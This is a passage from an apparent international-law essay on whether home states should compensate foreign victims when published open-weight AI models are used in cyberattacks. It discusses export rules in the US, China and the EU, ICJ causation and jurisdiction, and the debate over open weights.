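By July 2026 the debate in Washington had shifted to foreign models. Cheung and Wang report discussion of banning open-weight models by country of origin, or at least requiring companies to label a model's origin. According to an essay in Lawfare, the debate also included liability for companies that host Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

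The dispute was mainly about intellectual property, not criminal use of the models. Tech Policy Press describes the threatened restrictions as retaliation for alleged distillation, and China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) responded to the threats in July by addressing claims of stolen intellectual property. A model's origin is also a poor guide to its danger. An American model with K3's abilities would be just as useful to the people attacking State B's hospitals, and a ban on Chinese models would leave it available.

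Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but supports requiring developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This requirement is much closer to what State B needs, because it depends on the risk and would apply to both American and Chinese companies.

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, also ask whether anyone could implement a ban. A partial one seems feasible. The United States could order Hugging Face to remove the files and forbid American cloud companies to run them. Most businesses would comply, but criminals abroad would keep their copies. The attackers in the hypothetical case need a server in State D and a connection to the hospitals, so a ban in State B would not have stopped them.

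An article in Just Security opposes restricting American developers, arguing that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would instead push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. If that is right, one home state's restraint protects other countries only when the other home states join in. This is a serious objection to acting alone, but it also supports an agreement among home states.

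### China's talks and the draft of October 2026

China has come closer than the United States to a rule about releasing weights. From June 2026, its commerce ministry held private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the best future models inside China.

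Chinese scholars had been proposing tiers of this sort. Cheung and Wang report a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May, at a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court:

| Tier | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose technology | The developer files a notice |
| Strategic and frontier technology | Security assessment and real export controls |
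| Core technology that affects national security | No open release, or only a limited one |

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. The second category needs a threshold, because nearly every good coding model can find some weaknesses.

According to the same article, a senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's largest models changes little. He said that few people have enough computing power to threaten China's national security with them, and that the United States, which does, already has better models. His remark suggests that people in the industry have China's own safety in mind. His assessment may be fair for China, but it leaves out foreign targets such as a hospital with a weak security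 team, which a gang with a few rented servers can threaten.

On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or requires a licence. The prohibited items include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. The restricted items, which need a licence, include AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and the most powerful large models. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis in a Chinese magazine (荣, 2026), a model's core technology would be restricted if the model meets any one of three tests: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

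Kimi K3 exceeds the draft's parameter limit but is exempt because its weights are already public, and the draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also has over two trillion parameters, is not exempt because its weights are not public.

The treatment of a restricted, not-yet-public model under China's export rules depends on how it reaches foreigners. The commerce ministry explained the differences in a question-and-answer statement, which the state broadcaster 央视新闻 carried as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

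| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a connection to the developer's servers | No export licence |
| The developer installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Export licence |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |

The ministry says that under an automatic licence a company can, in most cases, export as soon as it has reported. A company that installs a restricted model for one foreign bank therefore needs an ordinary licence, while a company that gives the weights to everyone, including criminals, only has to report. Because the stricter requirement applies to the narrower release, the policy is much easier to understand as industrial policy than as an attempt to protect people abroad. China wants developers everywhere to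 build on its models but does not want a foreign company to acquire the technology for itself.

The prohibited category could be stricter, because a technology on that list cannot get a licence. A model that writes malicious code well might fall under it. The ministry's examples suggest that officials had specialised attack tools in mind, but the wording would give them some basis for stopping a particular release if they wanted to.

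Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft came out, pending a final version. The requirement covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. An open licence does this, so Moonshot arguably had to register Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the model's weights at the start of November. The ministry accepted comments until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). No final list had taken effect by early December.

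Even an automatic licence could affect a claim against the home state. Once a developer has reported a release as required, its government could no longer say it did not know about it. The government would also find it harder to defend not examining a model it had approved.

China has also shown that developers cannot easily escape its control by moving abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least two billion dollars. Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that it was off. The case weakens the worry that strict rules would drive developers to a more relaxed country, although uploading a model takes minutes and is therefore harder to stop than a sale that takes months.

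### The European Union as the receiving market

The European Union also contains a home state, France, where Mistral is based. However, the EU's AI Act mostly regulates models as a receiving state would. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act covers Moonshot because Europeans can obtain the company's models, and China does not have to consent.

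Under the Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, need not prepare the technical documentation otherwise required. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models from this exemption if their licences require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses, as K3's does for large companies that sell access to the model.

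The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American and Chinese rules. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation if they are capable enough. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, test the model against deliberate attack, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

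The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though for published weights that would achieve little.

The EU's rules come closest, of all those in force, to what State B would have wanted from State A. They require someone to test the model and deal with its risks, even if the developer plans to give it away. But the requirement comes from the receiving state rather than the developer's home state, which has several weaknesses. It depends on the developer caring about the receiving state's market. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, did not allow individuals and companies based in the EU to use them. Such a clause may keep law-abiding Europeans away from a model, but it does not stop a criminal elsewhere from using it against a European hospital. A small country would have even less influence, since a developer could ignore its rules and lose hardly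 any customers.

The EU AI Act requires a developer based in the EU, such as Mistral, to deal with systemic risks "at Union level". Testing for those risks will incidentally protect people elsewhere, because a model that cannot hack a hospital in France cannot hack one in Nigeria either. But the Act does not require Mistral to consider harm in Nigeria, and it gives Nigeria no right to a warning.

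### Whether governments act out of legal duty

None of these rules would give State B much evidence of customary law. Since the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice has looked for a sense of legal duty behind states' practice, and there is little sign that states adopted these rules out of such a duty.

China's explanation of its draft is the best candidate. The ministry said that if non-state actors or malicious organisations obtained technology such as automated malware generation, they might endanger national security and "the common security of humanity". That closely describes the danger in the hospital attack. But the ministry presented the draft as a routine revision under China's foreign trade law, in line with international practice, and mentioned no obligation to other countries.

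The ministry does mention obligations on other occasions. In July, it said new restrictions on 14 EU entities were meant partly to "perform non-proliferation and other international obligations" (MOFCOM, 2026). Those restrictions were a response to European sanctions, so the phrase may be little more than standard wording. Even so, its absence from the AI statement suggests that Beijing does not regard controlling AI exports as an obligation to anyone. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network, sees a wider change in the purpose of Chinese export controls, from preventing the spread of weapons towards deterrence and coercion in economic conflicts.

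The United States justifies its controls more openly by its national interest. The November regulation cites threats to US national security and foreign policy. A Lawfare essay critical of American policy describes it as an attempt to reserve the best models for the United States and deny them to rivals. Pursuing the national interest is not improper and may benefit other countries, but a government that restricts exports for its own safety can lift the restrictions when its interests change, as the United States did with the diffusion rule.

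State A could even cite this practice against State B, as evidence that governments plainly think themselves free to allow the release of model weights. The United States exempted published weights in its only general rule on the subject, and China proposes to allow the release of new ones almost automatically. The argument has some force, but less than it seems to, because a government may leave something uncontrolled without having considered whether international law permits that. The EU's treatment of systemic-risk models also counts against the argument.

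The Arms Trade Treaty suggests how the gap could close. Countries that had long decided for themselves where to sell weapons agreed by treaty to assess the danger to people abroad. For model weights, State B would do better to use the existing rules as evidence of carelessness, if it can establish a duty on some other ground. A home state whose law sets compute thresholds cannot easily claim that it could not tell which models to examine. From 16 October 2026, China in particular could not claim that it had failed to foresee criminals using AI to write malware.

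## One attack judged under every regime

Under existing international law, State A would probably pay nothing for the hospital attack. State B might obtain a declaration that State A had been careless, if a court ruled that the duty to prevent cross-border harm also applies to software. State B would almost certainly need a new treaty on model weights to recover its $200 million. The last three rows of the table describe hypothetical treaties of that kind, each modelled on an existing treaty.

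| Regime | What triggers responsibility | Is fault needed? | What State A must have known | Does State A pay? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | State A ordered, controlled or adopted the attack | Not separately | No separate test | No | International Court of Justice (ICJ), if both states consent |
| Duty to prevent cross-border harm | Lack of care over a risky activity | Yes | It knew or should have known of a risk of significant harm | Probably not; a declaration is likelier | ICJ, if both states consent |
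| Duty over the use of territory | Letting attackers use the territory | Yes | It knew or should have known of the operation | No, though States C and D might | ICJ, if both states consent |
| Human rights treaties | Failure to protect people within the state's jurisdiction | Yes | A foreseeable threat to life or health | Probably not | Regional courts and UN committees |
| Export and release rules | A company breaks a national rule | Depends on the rule | Not relevant | No | National regulators |
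| Seabed model | Careless supervision that causes damage | Yes | What the required tests would reveal | Yes, if proper care would have prevented the attack | A court named in the treaty |
| Space model | Damage caused by the model | No | Nothing | Yes, $200 million, though insurance may cover it | Negotiation, then a claims commission |
| Nuclear model | Damage caused by the model | No | Nothing | Only what the developer's insurance and assets do not cover | National courts |

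Most of these results depend on whether State A could still control the model, whether its carelessness caused the attack, and whether any court can hear the claim.

### Control ends with publication

Nearly all the regimes rest on the assumption that a state can still act on the source of the harm. The Trail arbitrators could limit the smelter's emissions, and State D can have a rented server shut down. No court could make a comparable order about published weights. A state that is breaking a duty must normally stop, and the International Court of Justice added in its climate opinion that stopping may mean revoking the laws and other measures that constitute the wrong. But if State A changed its law after a judgment, the model would remain on every computer that already had a copy.

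An order about future releases would be more useful. State B could ask for guarantees that State A would not repeat its carelessness, but judges do not grant these automatically, and the ICJ (2007) refused Bosnia's request for them in the Srebrenica case.

In the same case, Serbia kept its influence over the Bosnian Serb army throughout. On 14 July 1995, three days after Srebrenica fell, a European Union negotiator was still pressing President Milošević to get aid workers in. The Court found it enough that Serbia should have been aware of the serious danger, had the means to act and "manifestly refrained from using them". It did not require proof that Belgrade had been certain of a genocide or could definitely have prevented one. State A, by contrast, has such means only until the day the model is released, so a warning that arrives a day later is almost useless.

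The assessment before release therefore has to cover both what the model can do when tested and what other people could turn it into. Tests of K3 in July, for example, gave little indication of how much further training would improve its hacking ability by October. If no informed observer could have anticipated that improvement, State A would not be responsible for it, and nobody could correct the mistake.

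Druzin and colleagues argue that designers who go ahead without being able to predict a system's effects should bear more responsibility. That seems fair for a step nobody can reverse, but it is easier to apply to the developer than to a government that merely failed to intervene.

### The criminals' choice

State A would argue that the criminals, not the release, caused the damage. Developers can make a similar argument in national courts, where another person's deliberate act may break the chain of causation. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer would have to prove who the user was and that the user had defeated the model's safeguards, and possibly that the safeguards had been sufficient. In the hospital attack, the developer probably could not identify the user, and would struggle to defend safeguards that had done so badly in the public evaluation.

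*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) is more lenient towards developers. It would shift liability towards whoever removes the safeguards, although its example is a model that the developer hosts. When weights are published, this can leave victims with nobody to sue. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) raised that objection to the EU's draft AI Act, which would have placed liability for a dangerous altered model on the unknown person who altered and released it.

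A state cannot always avoid responsibility by pointing to other people's choices, because it may have had a duty to guard against those people. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the ICJ decided what Uganda owed for its war in Congo. Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri and so had a duty of vigilance there. It had to pay even for damage that independent rebel groups did in Ituri, unless it could prove that its own failures had not caused the damage. Outside Ituri, Uganda had not breached any such duty, and it owed reparations for the rebels' acts only where its support for them was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of the damage.

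On this reasoning, the criminals' free choice would not excuse State A if it had a duty to guard against the misuse of models, because the duty exists to prevent such misuse. Without that duty, their choice would be close to a complete defence. Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity, thinks that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation of an AI system might break the chain of causation. Training away a model's refusals is neither. But he is writing about AI systems that states deploy in their own cyber operations, and State A did not deploy one.

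### Substitute models

State A would have a better defence if the criminals could have used another model. Similar reasoning helped the Netherlands over Srebrenica, where Dutch peacekeepers helped to evacuate refugees while Bosnian Serb forces separated out the men, whom they later murdered. The Dutch Supreme Court found that continuing to help was not wrongful towards the men outside the peacekeepers' compound, because the Bosnian Serbs would have taken them anyway and the Dutch presence protected women and children from being trampled (*Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case*, 2019). State A could argue much the same if an equally capable model was already public and its own model was useful to defenders.

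The defence is less attractive when two home states have both been careless. Suppose State A and another country each allowed a similar model to be released without any assessment. State A argues that the criminals would otherwise have used the other country's model. If they had, that country would have made the same argument about State A's. Each state's carelessness would excuse the other's, and the hospitals would get nothing from either.

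A court could avoid this by asking what would have happened if every home state had met its obligations. Both models might then have been unavailable. State A could still point to models that their home states had lawfully allowed, so this approach would help State B only if careful governments would have stopped the comparable releases too.

### Three extra attacks in thirteen

Suppose criminals carry out 10 serious attacks on hospitals a year, and the number rises to 13 after State A's company publishes its model, with nothing else changed. The release then accounts for 3 of the 13 attacks, or 23%. The other 10 would have happened anyway, although criminals may have used the new model for some of them instead of an older one.

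A hospital that sues over one of these attacks can show only a 23% chance that it would have escaped without the release. Civil courts commonly ask whether the defendant's conduct more probably than not caused the loss, so all thirteen hospitals would lose. If each attack costs $200 million, the three extra attacks add $600 million a year to hospitals' losses. Hospitals would win only if the release more than doubled the number of attacks, from ten to above 20 a year. Every hospital attacked would then win, including the ten that would have been attacked anyway.

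Real figures would be much harder to interpret. If attacks occur at random at an average of 10 a year, about one year in five will have 13 or more even if no new model is released. Separating the effect of one release from chance would take several years of data, and by then most criminals would probably be using a newer model.

The 23% could also be too low. If criminals use the model for five attacks that would not otherwise have happened, and defenders use it to prevent two others, the total rises by only three even though the release caused five.

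Tracing the model would help some hospitals a good deal. In the simple version of the example, suppose investigators find that criminals used State A's model in only five of the 13 attacks. The three extra attacks must be among those five, so each of the five hospitals can now show a 60% chance that the release caused its loss, while the other eight have no claim.

These figures all concern the release, but State B has to connect its loss to State A's lack of care. If there was an even chance that a careful government would have approved the model anyway, the original 23% falls to about 12%.

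### What courts do with uncertain causes

The ICJ's test for causation appears stricter than a balance of probabilities. In the Srebrenica case, the court required a "sufficiently direct and certain" link, meaning it had to conclude with sufficient certainty that Serbia would have averted the genocide by meeting its obligations. It could not conclude this, so Bosnia received a declaration but no compensation. Under that test, a 23% chance that the state could have prevented the attack by meeting its obligations would not justify compensation, and even a 60% chance might not be enough.

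Dutch judges approached the same massacre differently. About 350 men had been inside the Dutch peacekeepers' compound without the Bosnian Serbs knowing, and the peacekeepers never offered them the choice of staying. The Dutch Supreme Court estimated that staying would have given them a 10% chance of escape and made the state liable for 10% of their relatives' damages. The appeal court had put the chance at 30% on the same events, so such estimates are clearly rough.

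The Dutch approach would give each of the 13 hospitals 23% of its loss, or about $46 million. Together they would receive $600 million, which equals the harm that the release added. Ten hospitals would get money for attacks that the release did not cause, and three would get far too little, but State A would pay the right total. State B could not treat this approach as international law because the Dutch courts were deciding a claim by relatives against the Dutch government.

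The Congo judgment, *Armed Activities*, would help State B more at the ICJ. Uganda cited the Srebrenica case to argue that the rebels would have done the damage anyway. The Court rejected the comparison, partly because Uganda had been an occupying power, and said that the causal link it requires may vary with the rule the state broke. State A has not occupied anything, so State B would still have to prove causation, but it could argue for a less demanding test than Bosnia faced in the Srebrenica case.

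The Court also awarded money without proof of each victim's loss. In exceptional cases, it can grant a global sum when the evidence leaves no doubt that a wrongful act caused an injury but does not allow a precise valuation. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion and received $325 million, of which $225 million was for deaths and other harm to people. The Court rejected the largest part of the claim, $5.7 billion for damage to the economy, because Congo had not proved a sufficient causal link.

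If all 13 attacks took place in State B, a global sum might solve the problem that defeats each hospital's separate claim. State B would be claiming for all its hospitals, so it could try to prove that State A's carelessness caused three of the attacks without identifying which three. If each attack took place in a different country, each government would be in the same position as a single hospital.

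The Court probably would not accept a percentage from State B on its own. Congo argued that Uganda should pay for 45% of all the war damage, which it said was the share of the country under Ugandan influence, and the Court found no basis for the figure in law or in fact. A percentage drawn from attack statistics would have a better factual basis, but neither the Srebrenica judgment nor the Congo judgment supports payment for a mere probability.

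A compensation fund can avoid the question. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the American fund for vaccine injuries, which makes roughly 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay all 13 hospitals.

### Finding a court

The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) describes three ways to consent. A state can accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in advance, for disputes with other states that have done the same. It can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court. It can submit a particular dispute after it has arisen, as the United States and Canada did over a maritime boundary in 1981.

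In *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*, Karsu (2026) counted 75 states that accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction as of March, fewer than two in five UN members. The United States accepted it in 1946 and withdrew in 1985, during Nicaragua's case against it. China's Nationalist government also accepted it in 1946, but Beijing disowned that acceptance in 1972. Most ICJ cases involving the United States are based on treaty clauses, but no treaty requires a home state to answer to the court for a release of weights. State B would probably have to ask for State A's consent after the attack, when State A would have strong reason to refuse.

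The war in Congo shows how much the Court's power depends on states' consent. Ugandan and Rwandan forces fought each other in the Congolese city of Kisangani. The Court could order Uganda to pay because Congo and Uganda had both accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, but it had no jurisdiction over Congo's case against Rwanda.

A state that wins a judgment may still not be paid. It can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States, China and France can each veto a resolution. The United States did so in 1986, when Nicaragua sought compliance with its judgment against the United States, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation five years later. China refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration over the South China Sea and rejects the 2016 award. Associated Press' *14 nations and the EU reaffirm 2016 ruling invalidating China's claims* (2026) notes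 that the United States has repeatedly called on China to comply.

State B could seek an advisory opinion on the law without State A's consent by persuading the UN General Assembly to request one. The Assembly did this for climate change, and 91 states and entities filed statements. An opinion that the duty to prevent harm covers software would not bind State A or award any money, but it would remove the biggest legal doubt about State B's claim.

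Patients could also sue State A in its own courts, as the Srebrenica families sued the Netherlands. A suit in the patients' own courts would be less promising because foreign states generally have immunity there. If State A were the United States, the patients would probably fail in American courts too, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims arising in a foreign country.

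### Settling without a court

Governments often settle reparation by negotiation, as the ICJ noted when it regretted that Congo and Uganda had failed to reach a settlement. State A might prefer to settle if it could pay without admitting responsibility, as the Soviet Union did over Cosmos 954. State B would have to accept less than its full loss, but it would not have to prove that the duty covers software.

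For a series of attacks, the two governments could set up a claims commission. The one that Eritrea and Ethiopia created after their war required clear and convincing evidence of damage but less rigorous proof of the amount, and it reduced its awards to allow for the uncertainty. This approach would suit a case in which the overall harm is clearer than any one victim's share. But a commission also needs both governments' consent, and State B might have to offer something in return. Iran agreed to a claims tribunal with the United States in 1981 as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages and released Iranian assets.

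If State A refuses to negotiate, State B may consider countermeasures, such as suspending its obligations under an aviation agreement between them. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, State B must first call on State A to comply and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end once State A complies. Since State A cannot take the weights back, State B would have to demand compensation or better control of future releases.

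Countermeasures are lawful only if State A actually broke international law, and State B makes that judgement at its own risk. If a court later held that the duty does not cover software, State B would itself be in breach. A small country that suspended trade or air services with the United States or China would also probably hurt itself more than the other country.

State B could more safely take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, which lawyers call retorsion. It could expel a diplomat, or stop buying the developer's services where its trade agreements allow it. It would not have to prove State A had been careless, but it would be unlikely to recover the $200 million this way.

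## Whether the home state should pay

State B would probably recover nothing today, but governments could change that by treaty, as they did for damage from satellites and nuclear reactors. Whether they should do so depends on how far a treaty would prevent attacks or compensate victims, and on how much it would burden people who use open models for ordinary purposes.

The rule would have to apply to every home state. An American official who wants China to pay for attacks that used Kimi K3 would have to accept American responsibility for Meta's models and for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. France would be responsible for Mistral's models.

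### Power, profit and victims without a vote

Posner and Sykes (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law*, compare a state's responsibility for its citizens to an employer's responsibility for its staff. They argue that a state should be liable for what private people do only if it can monitor them at reasonable cost and if claims against them do not deter them enough, because they cannot pay or no court can reach them. By the same logic, a homeowner is not liable for a careless plumber, because most homeowners cannot judge the plumbing and the plumber can often pay.

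State A meets both conditions with respect to the developer. Its officials know which companies to watch, and only they have direct authority over the developer before it publishes. The developer has $50 million to cover losses of $200 million. Weil (2024) adds in *The limits of liability* that some AI harms could be so large that no court could collect the damages, which leaves developers with too little reason to prevent them.

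However, State A cannot monitor the criminals at all, so the argument supports holding it responsible for allowing the release, but not for everything that strangers do afterwards.

Home states also gain from open models. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) reports that Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service, and that Moonshot's income from paid access has tripled since it released K3. China gains influence as other countries build on its companies' models. Tran finds little scholarly support for compensation schemes that the state fully underwrites, except where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. A government that promotes open weights as national strategy, rather than merely tolerating them, comes close to that exception.

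The patients in State B have no vote in State A. Posner and Sykes point out that citizens can tolerate some legal immunity for their own government because they have political means of restraining it, which foreigners generally lack. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, made a related argument for holding developers liable for reasonably foreseeable misuse, calling a release an "irreversible imposition of risk upon society". If society here includes other countries, people there bear the risk but cannot vote against the government that allowed it.

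It is less clear that liability would make governments more careful. Weil thinks officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. Posner and Sykes are more hopeful, because paying foreigners leaves politicians less money to spend on their own voters, but they knew of no empirical evidence that government agencies try to minimise such costs. A $200 million bill would be small relative to the American or Chinese government's budget. For a single attack of this size, compensating the hospitals is therefore a stronger reason for liability than deterring State A.

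### Who controls the harm

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, divides responsibility among the people who make each decision, instead of treating the release as the only one that counts. Developers control training and release, product builders control what data and tools the model can reach, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. If somebody runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the site's owner is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for its own decisions, such as how it handles a security flaw.

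This is a good argument against holding State A responsible for the attack as if its own officials had carried it out, but it gives little reason to excuse State A altogether, because State A controlled one of the choices. One of Buytaert's own examples supports State B's case. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for harm the customer later chooses to do. Buytaert also accepts that the release of a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last point at which anyone has meaningful control.

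His layers of control offer little protection in the hospital attack. The criminals build the product themselves, so nobody limits the model's permissions or requires a person to approve its actions. The remaining safeguards are the hospitals' security and whatever State D can do about the servers.

Buytaert would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and if blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. He counts mass casualties or comparably systemic harm as catastrophic. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that threshold, though he expected one to. The hospital attack might also fall short of it. But this is a test for forbidding publication, and a rule about payment can reasonably have a lower threshold, because State A could allow the release and still pay for the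 resulting harm.

### How much a release adds

The relevant danger is a model's marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this risk as minimal if a model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. If nearly every release poses such minimal risk, home-state responsibility would burden publication for very little gain in safety.

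OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. On a test of the practical know-how behind biological threats, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models performed comparably, so gpt-oss seems to have added little risk. But the best models on that test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the marginal risk from a new model can be small even when the overall danger is high.

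Small increases in capability can also add up to a large one. On Moonshot's exploit test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so each company could say its model added little to the other's. Both scored far higher than the original K3, which Moonshot had published only about three months before K3.1 Pro.

Comparing an open model with the version of o3 without refusals may make publication look safer than it is. That version stood in for what an attacker might get out of a closed model by tricking it, but criminals could not download it, and OpenAI could close the account of anyone who tricked the public version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also warns that a comparison on the day of release does not show what further training will add.

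K3 completed a whole simulated network attack in the British and American tests less than a year after AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) maintained that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is now out of date for hacking. Criminals have also begun to use open models. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) cites Google's discovery of malware that uses Qwen models to write code during a break-in.

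The total effect remains unknown, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open models over closed ones among the field's open questions. Open models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so if one country refuses a release, it may only delay criminals by months. A low marginal risk is a good reason for State A to pay less, or nothing if the release made no difference, but State A is still responsible for assessing that risk before the release.

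### The open letter and Amodei's reply

K3's debut prompted a public argument about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and 20 other organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and many more signed later. The signatories admitted that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than one company can. They also described closed models as single points of failure that can be breached or misused without outsiders noticing.

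Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that he had "never advocated" a ban, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported, and he rejected accusations that his company wanted protection from competition. In the statement Anthropic published, he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

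Amodei disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the testing would have to be global and include China.

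Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. The signatories have some evidence on cybersecurity. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems. But Hugging Face has skilled engineers, and a hospital without a security team gains much less from having the same model as its attackers. A software maker's fix also protects the hospital only once somebody installs it. Amodei is right that such questions should be settled by testing where possible, although it is easier to measure what a model does in a laboratory than to predict who will benefit from it.

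Neither text deals with compensation for foreign victims, but Amodei's proposal would give a home state most of what it needs to show that it took reasonable care. Even opponents of restrictions accept part of the proposal. AI Frontiers would, if necessary, require developers to get outside evaluations before release and share them with government institutes, and Buytaert also makes developers responsible for testing.

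Poorer countries have their own reasons to worry about a rule that discourages publication. Fedasiuk reports that DeepSeek and Qwen are becoming the default choice for developers in much of the Global South. Sharma attributes their appeal to low cost and control, because a government can keep the files and run them on its own machines. But the government still depends on foreign companies for new versions, so a rule that stopped new releases would hurt it even if its old copies kept working.

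That is a serious objection to a ban, but not to a duty of care. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) compares an exemption for open models with the discredited doctrine that charities should be immune from lawsuits. People who give something away for the public good should still have to take care. The countries that gain most from free models may also have the hospitals least able to withstand an attack.

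### Companies that move

If State A imposes costly rules, its developers may leave. Weil expects strong liability in one country to push AI development to other countries. Fedasiuk warns that each added compliance requirement may send developers to less regulated alternatives, including Chinese ones with no screening. The open letter's signatories feared that premature restrictions would "drive innovation overseas".

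The objection is strongest if State A acts alone. Under a general treaty, a developer's new home state would become responsible for its releases, and would have to decide whether the jobs and taxes were worth the risk. This reply depends on the new home state joining the treaty and being able to pay, and a sponsor of convenience might meet neither condition. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments, which would at least let victims pursue a developer's assets after it moved.

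Moving a leading developer abroad is also hard, because the company needs staff, investors and a great deal of computing power. But it might keep all of those at home and publish the files through a foreign subsidiary. To cover such cases, a treaty would have to take into account who controls the developer, as the seabed rules do for mining companies.

### A government that must pay will want control

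A state that pays for harm caused by published models will want to control what people publish. It might start with leading models and then extend its checks to smaller ones, training methods and security research. A government that already censors its critics could use the same powers against them. Posner and Sykes warn more generally that excessive liability leads to wasteful monitoring and discourages valuable activities.

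The rules could also favour closed developers. AI Frontiers argues that a company that keeps its weights private can comply with licensing and liability rules more easily than one that releases them, and that users would end up depending on a few large firms. A state might approve only releases from companies rich enough to reimburse it.

A high threshold of danger would exempt papers and ordinary software from the rule, and a deadline for official decisions and a right to appeal to a court would also help. These safeguards would not remove the problem, because a dangerous open-weight model is itself a publication, and officials who are held responsible for mistakes will tend to refuse doubtful cases. But governments are already taking such powers for their own reasons, as the American order against Anthropic's models showed in June. Without a duty to foreigners, they have little reason to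 use those powers to protect people abroad.

### A release worth 100

Liability can lead State A to refuse a release that would do more good than harm. Suppose a release brings benefits of 100, 40 to people in State A and 60 to people elsewhere. The expected harm (the possible losses multiplied by their probability) is 60, of which only 5 falls in State A. If State A is liable for all the harm abroad, it bears the full 60 but gains only 40, so it has reason to refuse.

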